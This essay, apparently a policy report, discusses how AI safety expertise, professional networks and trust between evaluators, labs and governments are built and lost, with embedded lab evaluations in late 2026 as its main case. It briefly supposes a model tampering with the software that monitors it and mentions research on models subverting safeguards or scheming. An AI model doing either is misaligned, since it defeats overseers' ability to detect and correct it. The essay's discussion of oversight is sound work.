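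Iraq's nuclear weapons program is a closer test of whether money can replace tacit knowledge. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from abroad. By 1991 it still had not settled on a bomb design, and a shortage of skilled people was one of its main problems. But Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which pushed Iraq toward uranium separation, a harder way to get material for a bomb.

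Many of the designers interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say that computers couldn't replace experience. But the few who favored a ban didn't deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The United States first stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, for three years. During that time, designers came to rely on and trust their computer programs more, and toward the end some senior people left. One interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." A group may therefore become more confident as it loses its judgment.

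In a reply to this work, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, treats tacit knowledge as something people make in their exchanges with one another. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence, for example, factory staff who found a scratch on a weapon part asked the laboratory's designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. The factory staff knew how the part was made and the designers knew what it had to do, so the answer came from the exchange between them. If Sims is right, interviewing experts before they retire will preserve less of their knowledge than one might hope, and rehiring one without their old colleagues will restore only part of what the group could do.

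### Fogbank

The US government has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The government stopped making Fogbank after the Cold War and dismantled the main plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, decided to produce it again.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left (*Nuclear Weapons*, 2009). The first refurbished warhead was a year late. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited.

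The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had problems, but conceded that the retirements made the work harder. The Center reads the GAO's findings as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise.

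The NNSA certainly managed the project badly. The new plant opened about a year late, which almost exactly matches the delay to the warhead. The agency also made too little use of a small pilot plant, and in 2000 it dropped the idea of a substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. But the schedule included two years for test production largely because the agency had to relearn the process. Better managers would have protected that time, but they would have needed less of it if experienced staff had still been there.

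According to a 2009 Los Alamos journal article summarized in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and got a purer product than before, but the warhead needed the old impurity. The original workers may not have known this either. If so, even careful interviews with all of them would have missed it, whereas if production had never stopped, they would have kept adding the impurity unknowingly.

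Good records can still save a lot of work. Staff at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, documented in detail how they made the plutonium cores of thousands of weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) reports that the people who make the cores today still use those documents. The laboratory also has an AI chatbot that searches more than two million files. Staff had calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalog eight decades of documents. The head of the division responsible for this data still stresses mentorship, to pass on lessons that aren't in any manual or database.

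### What is tacit in AI safety

Knowing how to choose a research question is largely tacit, as the earlier account of research taste suggests. A published paper presents the question that worked out, but it rarely mentions the ones the researchers dropped or how they knew to drop them.

Researchers also have to notice when a result is an artifact, meaning it comes from how they ran the test and not from the model. If a model's score on a hacking test falls by half after an update, the model may have become less able, it may refuse more often, or the testing software may be cutting off its longer answers. A checklist can include all three explanations, but the next model's score may fall for a reason nobody has seen before.

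Judging whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is harder still. An evaluator might test for deception by asking a model to play a character with a secret, but a model that hides the secret may only be following instructions. Whether the result is evidence of how the model treats real users depends on how it interpreted the prompt, and evaluators have no standard way to determine that.

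Some of this knowledge gets written down over time, because people add a common artifact to the checklist once someone has described it. New models then create new problems that only experienced people recognize.

AI safety researchers can rerun software, which gives them a big advantage over weapons designers. A nuclear test was expensive and destroyed the instruments closest to the explosion, and designers couldn't put sensors where they most wanted them without stopping the bomb from working. A safety researcher with an open model can repeat a short experiment a hundred times in an afternoon, change one word of the prompt and save every number the model computes. So a new safety team should be able to recover lost skills much faster than a new weapons laboratory could. Closed models are a partial exception, since a company may withdraw a model that outsiders need to repeat an old experiment.

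In another way, evaluators are worse off than weapons designers, who argued about why a test had failed but seldom about whether it had. Evaluators have no such check on their judgment, because when a model passes every test, it may be safe or the tests may have missed something. Repeating a badly designed test only makes people more confident in the same wrong answer. Rerunning tests therefore helps people learn to spot artifacts but teaches them much less about whether a test measures the right thing.

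### Which writings last

Plutonium behaves as it did when Rocky Flats was open, so the plant's records are still accurate. AI changes quickly. Notes on one model's prompts go out of date when that model does, but a description of its internal workings is useful for as long as people build models in a similar way. Company safety frameworks go out of date when new models can do things the companies didn't expect.

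Advice on method, such as how to choose a comparison group, check a scoring program or estimate uncertainty, stays useful longer because it hardly depends on how anyone builds AI. A clear description of a problem can also outlast the systems that first showed it. For example, any system trained to get a high score may find a way to get it without doing the task. Incident reports keep some value too, because they record what went wrong.

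Authors can make their work last longer by giving reasons. Suppose a protocol requires stopping an agent after eight hours because earlier agents had stopped making progress by then. Unless the protocol includes that reason, a reader in 2030 won't know whether to keep the limit. Knowing the reason lets the reader check whether it still holds and choose a new limit if it doesn't.

### Papers without people who understand them

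Until recently, a good paper was fairly strong evidence that at least one person understood its subject. The program committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assumes this. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their result or say what to work on next.

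For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions and posts every paper publicly under its authors' names. Everyone may use AI but must disclose it. One author must also appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and the public list has 1,665. Submissions to ICLR, one of the three conferences in the count of safety papers, tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000.

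The rules reflect the committee's worry, but they don't measure how many authors fail to understand their papers. Some of the growth surely comes from experts who work faster with AI. Still, the worry applies at least as much to AI safety. If a computer has checked a proof, the theorem is true even if its authors can't explain it. But no computer can confirm that an experiment on deception measured deception, so readers depend more on the authors' judgment.

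People can come to understand a paper that nobody understood at first. In late 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Aaronson describes in *Podcast about the Topic* how Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied the proof with several other leading experts and GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in two whiteboard talks.

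But this was one famous result, and some of the best people in the area had time for it. AI safety researchers can't give every paper that much attention. At two hours per paper, one person could have read all the safety papers in the 2019 count in 18 hours. Reading the 2026 papers would take 50 forty-hour weeks, even without counting NeurIPS.

### What to write down and whom to keep

Published text barely deteriorates, but it can become less useful within months if it describes one model, or stay useful for decades if it explains a method. Published knowledge builds on itself because each author can start from earlier work, as long as someone has time to read it and can tell which results to trust. Money can buy copies immediately, and AI makes new papers easier to produce, but people who can judge those papers are scarce.

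Tacit knowledge survives in groups that keep doing the work and can disappear when they stop or break up. It builds up more slowly than written knowledge because a newcomer has to work beside someone who has it. A funder in a hurry can get it only by hiring people away from other groups. AI safety researchers can probably learn to spot artifacts in much less than the five years weapons designers needed to become useful, but learning to judge whether a test is valid may take as long because feedback is slow.

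It is worth paying evaluators to record which tests they abandoned and why, while they still remember. When a senior person plans to leave, the organization should hire a successor early enough for the two to run several evaluations together.

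## Professional networks

An official who needs an expert on AI agents can collect fifty names from staff pages in an afternoon, but the pages won't show who has investigated a real incident, who is about to change jobs, or whose results colleagues have learned to double-check. Someone who has worked with several of these experts may be able to tell the official all of this in one phone call.

People also get news through their networks before anyone publishes it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, explains that many of the field's ideas are unwritten, and that people pass them on over lunch at AI companies and shared offices.

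Networks also match people to jobs. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Asya that 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working on AI safety when he was a student. He already knew some of them but had never approached them about AI safety. An employer with 670 applications for one post can't test every applicant, so a supervisor's recommendation matters a lot.

### Groups that know who knows what

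Psychologists use the term transactive memory for the way members of a group remember different things and rely on one another for the rest. Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s by studying couples, in which one partner might keep track of the bills and the other of birthdays. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) reviews later research on groups, including anesthesia teams and air traffic controllers.

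In a 1995 experiment, Liang and colleagues taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained together stayed together, and the rest joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Lewis and Herndon report that later studies, in laboratories and workplaces, have consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

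Even without such a system, a group can remember more than one person can. If three people each remember a random half of the steps, together they will remember about seven-eighths of them. Critics reanalyzed experiments that compared groups with individuals and concluded that the groups had been bad at pooling what they knew. This objection is weaker against the radio experiment because it compared groups with other groups.

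Lewis and Herndon stress that transactive memory requires members not only to know who knows what, but also to specialize in different things and have habits for sending new information to the right person and getting it back later. In a practiced team of evaluators, someone who finds a strange error in a log takes it straight to the person who understands the test environment. A staff directory can help identify that person, but it can't create the habit of going to them.

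A group's habits for dividing work can do harm when its members change. In a laboratory study that Lewis and Herndon describe, groups that swapped one member for a newcomer kept using their old division of labor and did worse. When a coach had such groups pause to discuss what the current members knew, the problem disappeared, and they did better than groups that had kept all their members. An evaluator that borrows staff in a crisis could hold the same kind of discussion in an hour.

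Strangers sometimes work well together without transactive memory. Lewis and Herndon cite research on groups that formed in response to emergencies and coordinated well even though their members and goals kept changing. They also cite an argument that experts with conflicting goals may keep useful knowledge to themselves. Researchers at rival AI companies may know whom to call about a problem but be unable to discuss it.

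### How quickly ties disappear

The sociologist Ronald Burt studied how long working relationships last among bankers in one large organization. Once a year for four years, the bankers named colleagues with whom they had done frequent and substantial business, as Raeder, Lizardo and colleagues (2011) explain in *Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts*. About nine in ten bridges, which are ties between people whose groups otherwise have little contact, were gone a year later. Ties lasted longer if the two people had colleagues in common or had already worked together for a long time.

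The figure probably overstates how much a field like AI safety would lose. Burt's *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (2000) reports that the firm asked its bankers about the past year's business to help set bonuses. The data would therefore omit a tie between two bankers who did no major business together that year, even if either would still have taken the other's call, which may be enough in an emergency.

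Phone records cover far more people, though most calls have nothing to do with work. In *The Dynamics of a Mobile Phone Network* (2007), less than 40% of ties survived 15 days, but more than 20% survived a year. The share that survives roughly halves each time the period becomes 16 times as long. Most of the loss therefore happens early, and a tie that has lasted several months has a good chance of lasting much longer.

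Navarro, Miritello and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal patterns behind the strength of persistent ties*, followed about 13,700 ties through 19 months of calls. Like Burt, they found that ties between people with no shared contacts ended more often. But how often and how regularly two people talked was a much better predictor of whether their tie lasted than their shared contacts were. If two people went more than eight times their usual gap without a call, the tie had most likely ended. For two people who usually talk every two weeks, that is about four months.

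Regular contact may therefore preserve bridges. But this is only a correlation. People also call less when they have already lost interest, and then a reminder to call won't help much.

*Reorganization and Tie Decay Choices* (Kleinbaum, 2017) better separates people's choice to keep in touch from their opportunity to do so. A business school randomly assigned its MBA students to class sections, then randomly reshuffled them, so chance determined which students stopped seeing each other in class. Students tended to keep up with people who were useful to them, who returned their friendship, or who shared other friends with them. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for an AI company will probably stay in touch with old colleagues who know one another, but may lose touch with the only official they knew at a ministry.

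### How two people found their jobs

Asya collected career histories that show how one contact leads to another. Max Nadeau had expected human-level AI since high school but didn't know that anyone was working on its safety. At Harvard he met Stephen Casper, who helped him learn practical machine learning, and someone else who introduced him to the organizers of a small retreat in California in 2022.

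At the retreat Nadeau talked to Tao Lin, who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research. He had three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the area but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, for which he took a semester off. During the internship he got to know Ajeya Cotra, who had offered him a job by the time he graduated. He is now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, and calls his attendance at the retreat "extremely random".

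Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety student group and made most of his close friends there. At one of the student group's retreats, he met and talked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He applied to MATS, spent the program at Redwood, took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since. He thinks he probably wouldn't have the job without that conversation.

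Both men got their trial through contacts, but they had to be good at the work, since Redwood could watch each of them for weeks or months before offering anything permanent. Through the network, Redwood also learned that people it already knew had met the candidates and thought they were worth a try, which a résumé couldn't have shown.

Asya chose these histories because they were successes and admits that they are partly "cherry-picked". They show how a network can produce a career, but not how often it does. Presumably many other students went to a retreat and then chose unrelated careers. The survey of career influences described earlier covers more people but also lacks a comparison group.

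### More people than anyone can know

Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, but each person can keep up only a limited number of working ties. Kenna and Berche described this limit for research groups, and it applies to a whole field too. The table uses an assumed limit of 20 ties per person.

| People in the field | Possible pairs | Ties they can keep up | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
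| 10 | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,000 | 2% |

AI safety had about a thousand people in the 2025 count. In a field that size, two people picked at random almost certainly don't know each other, whereas in a field of ten everyone knows everyone. Past a certain size, new members add professional ties only in proportion to their number, so compounding is much weaker than the number of possible pairs would suggest.

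Go-betweens can make up for much of this. Suppose 400 people work in 20 teams of 20, and everyone knows their own team. If one person in each team also knows their counterpart in every other team, that adds only 190 ties, and anyone can reach anyone else through at most two go-betweens. For all 400 people to know each other directly would take 79,800 ties.

The arrangement is fragile. Each go-between has 38 ties to keep up, twice as many as a teammate. If a go-between resigns, the team loses all its outside contacts at once. If the ties between teams disappeared as fast as Burt's bridges, only 19 of the 190 would be left after a year. Adding a second go-between to each team would take little effort and help protect against these losses.

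Go-betweens can also improve a field's ideas. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt studied managers at a large American electronics company. Opinions are more alike within groups than between them, and managers whose contacts spanned several groups had more than their share of the good ideas, as well as better pay and more promotions. Part of the reason may be that able managers attract contacts from all over the company.

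A close colleague can be a better source of news than a distant contact. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) points out that people talk less to contacts in other groups. If an evaluator hears 100 things a month from a close colleague, 10 of them new, and 5 from an acquaintance in government, 4 of them new, the colleague supplies more news. But one of the acquaintance's four items might be that a testing law will pass next month, which the evaluator may have had no other way to learn early.

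Shared offices let people maintain many ties with little effort. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, hosts several AI safety organizations and visiting researchers, so people from different groups can meet at lunch without arranging it. Remote work seems to have the opposite effect. *Contingent bridge supervision* (Jannace and Burt, 2024) reports that people working from home kept their strong ties within their own part of an organization but tended to lose their ties to other parts.

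Conferences are good for introducing people but less good for keeping them in touch. According to *Ties that last* (2013), people form ties when they find desirable and similar traits in a stranger, and keep those ties because of the quality of the relationship and the experiences they share. An organizer who wants a conference to matter a year later should probably spend part of the budget on small joint projects soon after the event, when new ties are most likely to lapse.

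### The cost of hiring friends of friends

The routes Nadeau and Kaufman took from Harvard are harder to follow elsewhere. An equally able student at a university with no AI safety group would have had no reading group, no retreat invitation and no conversation with Shlegeris. Older outsiders have a similar problem. Khvostov, who was trying to enter the field from media and editorial work, wrote that newcomers can't tell which kinds of evidence employers value, and asked for concrete examples, such as a small evaluation that others can rerun.

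How far insiders dominate depends on who counts as an insider. For example, in a 2026 exchange about METR's staff, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that only two or three employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes. Five of the 14 had spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and several others had worked for organizations that fund AI safety.

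Barnes conceded that the original wording was an overstatement, but maintained that most of the 14 had never held a full-time technical safety job. Both accounts can be largely right. METR seems to have found many people who had been on the edges of the field for years as students, summer fellows or grantmakers, and given them their first full-time technical post. Networks are useful when they make such hiring possible, and in this case it took few experienced researchers from other groups.

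The makeup of METR's staff doesn't show whether METR overlooked better candidates from outside the field. People who have worried about AI for years are more likely to apply, so a fair hiring process could also have produced this staff. Comparing the success rates of equally skilled applicants with and without contacts in the field would be a better test.

The field is also concentrated in a few places. METR's 2024 *Technical Recruiter* advertisement required the new hire to work from its Berkeley office at least half the time. Working near Constellation makes it easier to meet colleagues, but people who can't move to California miss those chances and are less likely to hear about job openings.

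A closed network can mislead its members about what experts think. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed 54 AI safety experts and got 19 replies. Most respondents thought that involvement with effective altruism generally improved people's safety work. The organizers warned that they had sampled experts whom their own colleagues knew well, and that these colleagues were less likely to know people with the opposite view. The respondents wanted more information security experts, policymakers and senior machine learning researchers in the field.

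People who agree on the basics can divide up work quickly in an emergency, but they may all miss the same danger or misjudge the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes a technical community focused on existential risk for raising the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal.

Employers can keep the benefits of personal recommendations while reducing the harm. They could use recommendations to decide whom to test, reserve some places for applicants nobody knows, and give everyone the same work trial. Funders could also pay people to connect the field with other professions, which would add much more than another retreat for people who already know one another.

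### Keeping in touch before a crisis

People who work together need little deliberate effort to maintain their ties. Ties to people in other professions probably weaken fastest, and evaluators may need them most in a crisis, when they have to find incident investigators, security specialists and lawyers. A one-hour call every three months with each of 30 such contacts would take 120 hours a year, or three working weeks. Most organizations could spare that time.

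While a professional network is small, its growth compounds, because each member can introduce newcomers to the others. Once people have as many contacts as they can manage, further growth depends on go-betweens, offices and events, which cost money every year.

A funder can pay to have introductions made within days and a conference held within months. Hiring a well-connected person brings in their contacts at once, though their old employer may lose those contacts. Learning who does good work under pressure takes longer because people have to work together first, and new working relationships may end within a few months. An organization that wants to call on people in other fields should start at least a year ahead, with a small joint project or a drill. Even then, a personal contact can't commit their institution to granting access, which also depends on trust between the institutions.

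## Trust between evaluators, companies and governments

Trust here means the expectation that an evaluator will behave well, which companies, regulators and the public rely on when they take risks. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a company's new model has been interfering with the software that monitors it. To check, the evaluator needs records that the company's competitors would value. If the suspicion proves correct, a regulator has to decide whether to delay the model's release based on a report it can't fully check. If the evaluator clears the model, the public has to decide whether to believe the evaluator.

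Companies have their own reasons to take the risk. OpenAI says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation", in which a team concludes that its own work is sound.

### Competence, discretion and independence

People trust an evaluator's competence if they think it would notice a serious problem, its discretion if they expect it to keep secrets, and its independence if they think it would publish the same findings no matter whom they hurt. An evaluator can have some of these kinds of trust without the others. Outsiders may consider a company's safety team competent and discreet but have little reason to think it independent. A university group with no ties to the industry may be independent but have no record of handling trade secrets.

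An evaluator's discretion often conflicts with its independence. Companies have more reason to invite back an evaluator that agrees to withhold information, but the public then has more reason to wonder what was withheld. A blacked-out paragraph in a report might protect a trade secret or the company's reputation, and readers usually can't tell which. Evaluators can ease the conflict by agreeing with the company beforehand that they may describe what they were unable to see or publish.

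Competence can also conflict with independence, because many of the people who best understand a company's systems used to work there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept this arrangement from oil or tobacco companies.

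*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1's checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff currently work for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor, but not on whether they recently did or are about to. METR could correctly answer "No" to that question for its assessment of Anthropic, even though one person on the assessment was discussing a job at the company. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

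METR does more than the checklist requires. It disclosed the job talks in its report and refuses donations even from employees of the leading AI companies. Neither of Bak-Coleman's articles shows that a conflict of interest changed a finding. But the test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less, and an evaluator can fail that test without having done anything wrong.

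### Why money can't buy trust

Dierickx and Cool quote Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1974 that trust is hard to buy: "If you have to buy it, you already have some doubts" about the purchase. If a company pays an evaluator for a favorable report, the payment is a reason to disbelieve the report, and a larger payment is a stronger reason.

Arrow thought trust had economic value even though nobody could trade it on a market. He called it an externality, the economist's term for an effect on people outside a deal. For example, if one evaluator leaks a company's secrets, other companies may turn away evaluators who have never leaked anything.

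Money can help an evaluator earn trust by paying for secure computers and a second team to check results. Enough independent funding can also help it survive a dispute with a company. But the evaluator still needs what Dierickx and Cool call a history of honest dealings.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

The psychologist Paul Slovic described the best-known test of this idea in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). Slovic and colleagues gave 103 university students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 7. Bad news generally had a much stronger effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal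 authority to shut it down.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because covering up a safety problem is a bigger event than going a year without one. White and Eiser (2005) found that the size of the asymmetry depended on how specific the information was and how risky people thought the technology was.

People's existing beliefs also affect how news changes their trust. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news, but the difference varied with people's attitudes to the food. Many people in Britain opposed it, so bad news often confirmed what they already thought.

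These studies asked people how they would react to imaginary news, but in *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow observed how people acted when money was involved. Players could pass money to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return half of it or nothing. When partners kept everything at first and then behaved well for several rounds, players trusted them again. If the partners had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and later good behavior.

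Even an unbiased company has reason to lose trust in an evaluator faster than it gains it. Suppose the company thinks a new evaluator is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% chance of a leak in each assessment, or careless, with a 20% chance. One assessment without a leak raises the company's estimate that the evaluator is careful from 50% to 55%. A leak instead cuts it to 5%. The evaluator would then need about 14 assessments without a leak to get back to 50%, which would take seven years at two a year, and the company might never offer it another assessment.

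Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had audited. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had almost no business left.

### The pledges of September 2026

Outsiders used to test most models only in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company before its release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could examine both the unreleased model and the monitoring.

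In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should control how fast they develop the most advanced AI and begin by letting in embedded evaluators, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Both said they would welcome outsiders with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

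On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out their terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted:

- evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings
- several evaluation organizations at each company, free to report disagreements
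- publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report
- the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Even these signatories accepted that companies may keep some secrets. They wanted to limit which ones, and for how long.

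### Three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Early coverage, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), raised the possibility that some material had gone to an outside AI safety organization.

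*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

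Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

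Wang's case had no obvious connection to METR. An executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a leak to the news site The Information.

OpenAI says its rules were clear, but the researchers say some were still being written. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the rules or Korbak's messages to METR. The researchers may have misjudged what they could share, or OpenAI may have punished conduct it had previously accepted. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be more guarded with evaluators. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to say exactly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

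Existing protections may not cover employees who report concerns to METR. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and affirms their right to report to government agencies, but METR isn't a government agency.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

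| Organization | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR chooses its priorities within the agreed access |
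| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. But Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access was not comparable to an employee's.

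Apollo's evaluators can't publish what they learn in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that there were no standards for such work yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships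 over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent inspection. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire in 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out, so a competitor of OpenAI may own part of an organization examining OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz still considered all four good choices and welcomed the program, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

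### Apollo's complaint

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's whole assessment to "one part of one model's training." It also reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to Apollo trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to test.

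OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". Checkpoints are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. The plural "models" is hard to reconcile with access to one part of one model's training. But the word "selected" left the choice to OpenAI, and Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests more might follow. The talks were still going on when Faisal's report appeared on December 5.

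By complaining in public, Apollo showed outsiders that it would criticize its host, but it risked annoying the people who would decide how much more it could see.

### Relationships or company goodwill?

Years of cooperation may have made this access possible. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and later published research with OpenAI on preventing models from scheming against their developers. METR had run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. When OpenAI needed outside investigators after the Hugging Face incident, it could call people it had already worked with. An equally talented group it did not know would probably not have been on site within weeks.

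The other reading is that access depends on a company's goodwill, whatever its relationship with the evaluator. Apollo's history with OpenAI did not prevent the dispute over its scope. Years of cooperation had also not led to employee-level access before September, when Altman followed Anthropic's pledge during a period of public alarm.

OpenAI seems to have chosen outsiders it already had relationships with, but public pressure and competition explain when it acted better than those relationships do. OpenAI alone decided how much to show. Goodwill is therefore a poor basis for the most important investigations, because a company has the strongest reason to keep outsiders away when it has found something alarming in its own model.

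### What a legal right of entry would replace

In the American nuclear industry, giving inspectors employee-level access is a legal duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. Federal rules require plants to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the plant's security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

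AI companies have fewer such duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages serious risks, partly to comply with a California law, but a company's description of its own procedures is no substitute for an inspection. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to a model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

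An evaluator with a right like this no longer depends on the company's goodwill, so it has less reason to soften a report in the hope of being invited back. The law can also punish those who leak secrets, so that companies don't have to rely as much on inspectors' discretion. If a regulator chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all AI companies, the public would have less reason to suspect that a company had picked a friendly one.

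The law can't make an evaluator competent, though. An inspector with access to every company document may still not know which training records matter. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. Even if that is true, it is a reason to hire and train experts, since officials will have trouble acquiring the expertise if they never see inside a company. The EU's AI Office, for example, pays METR for technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems.

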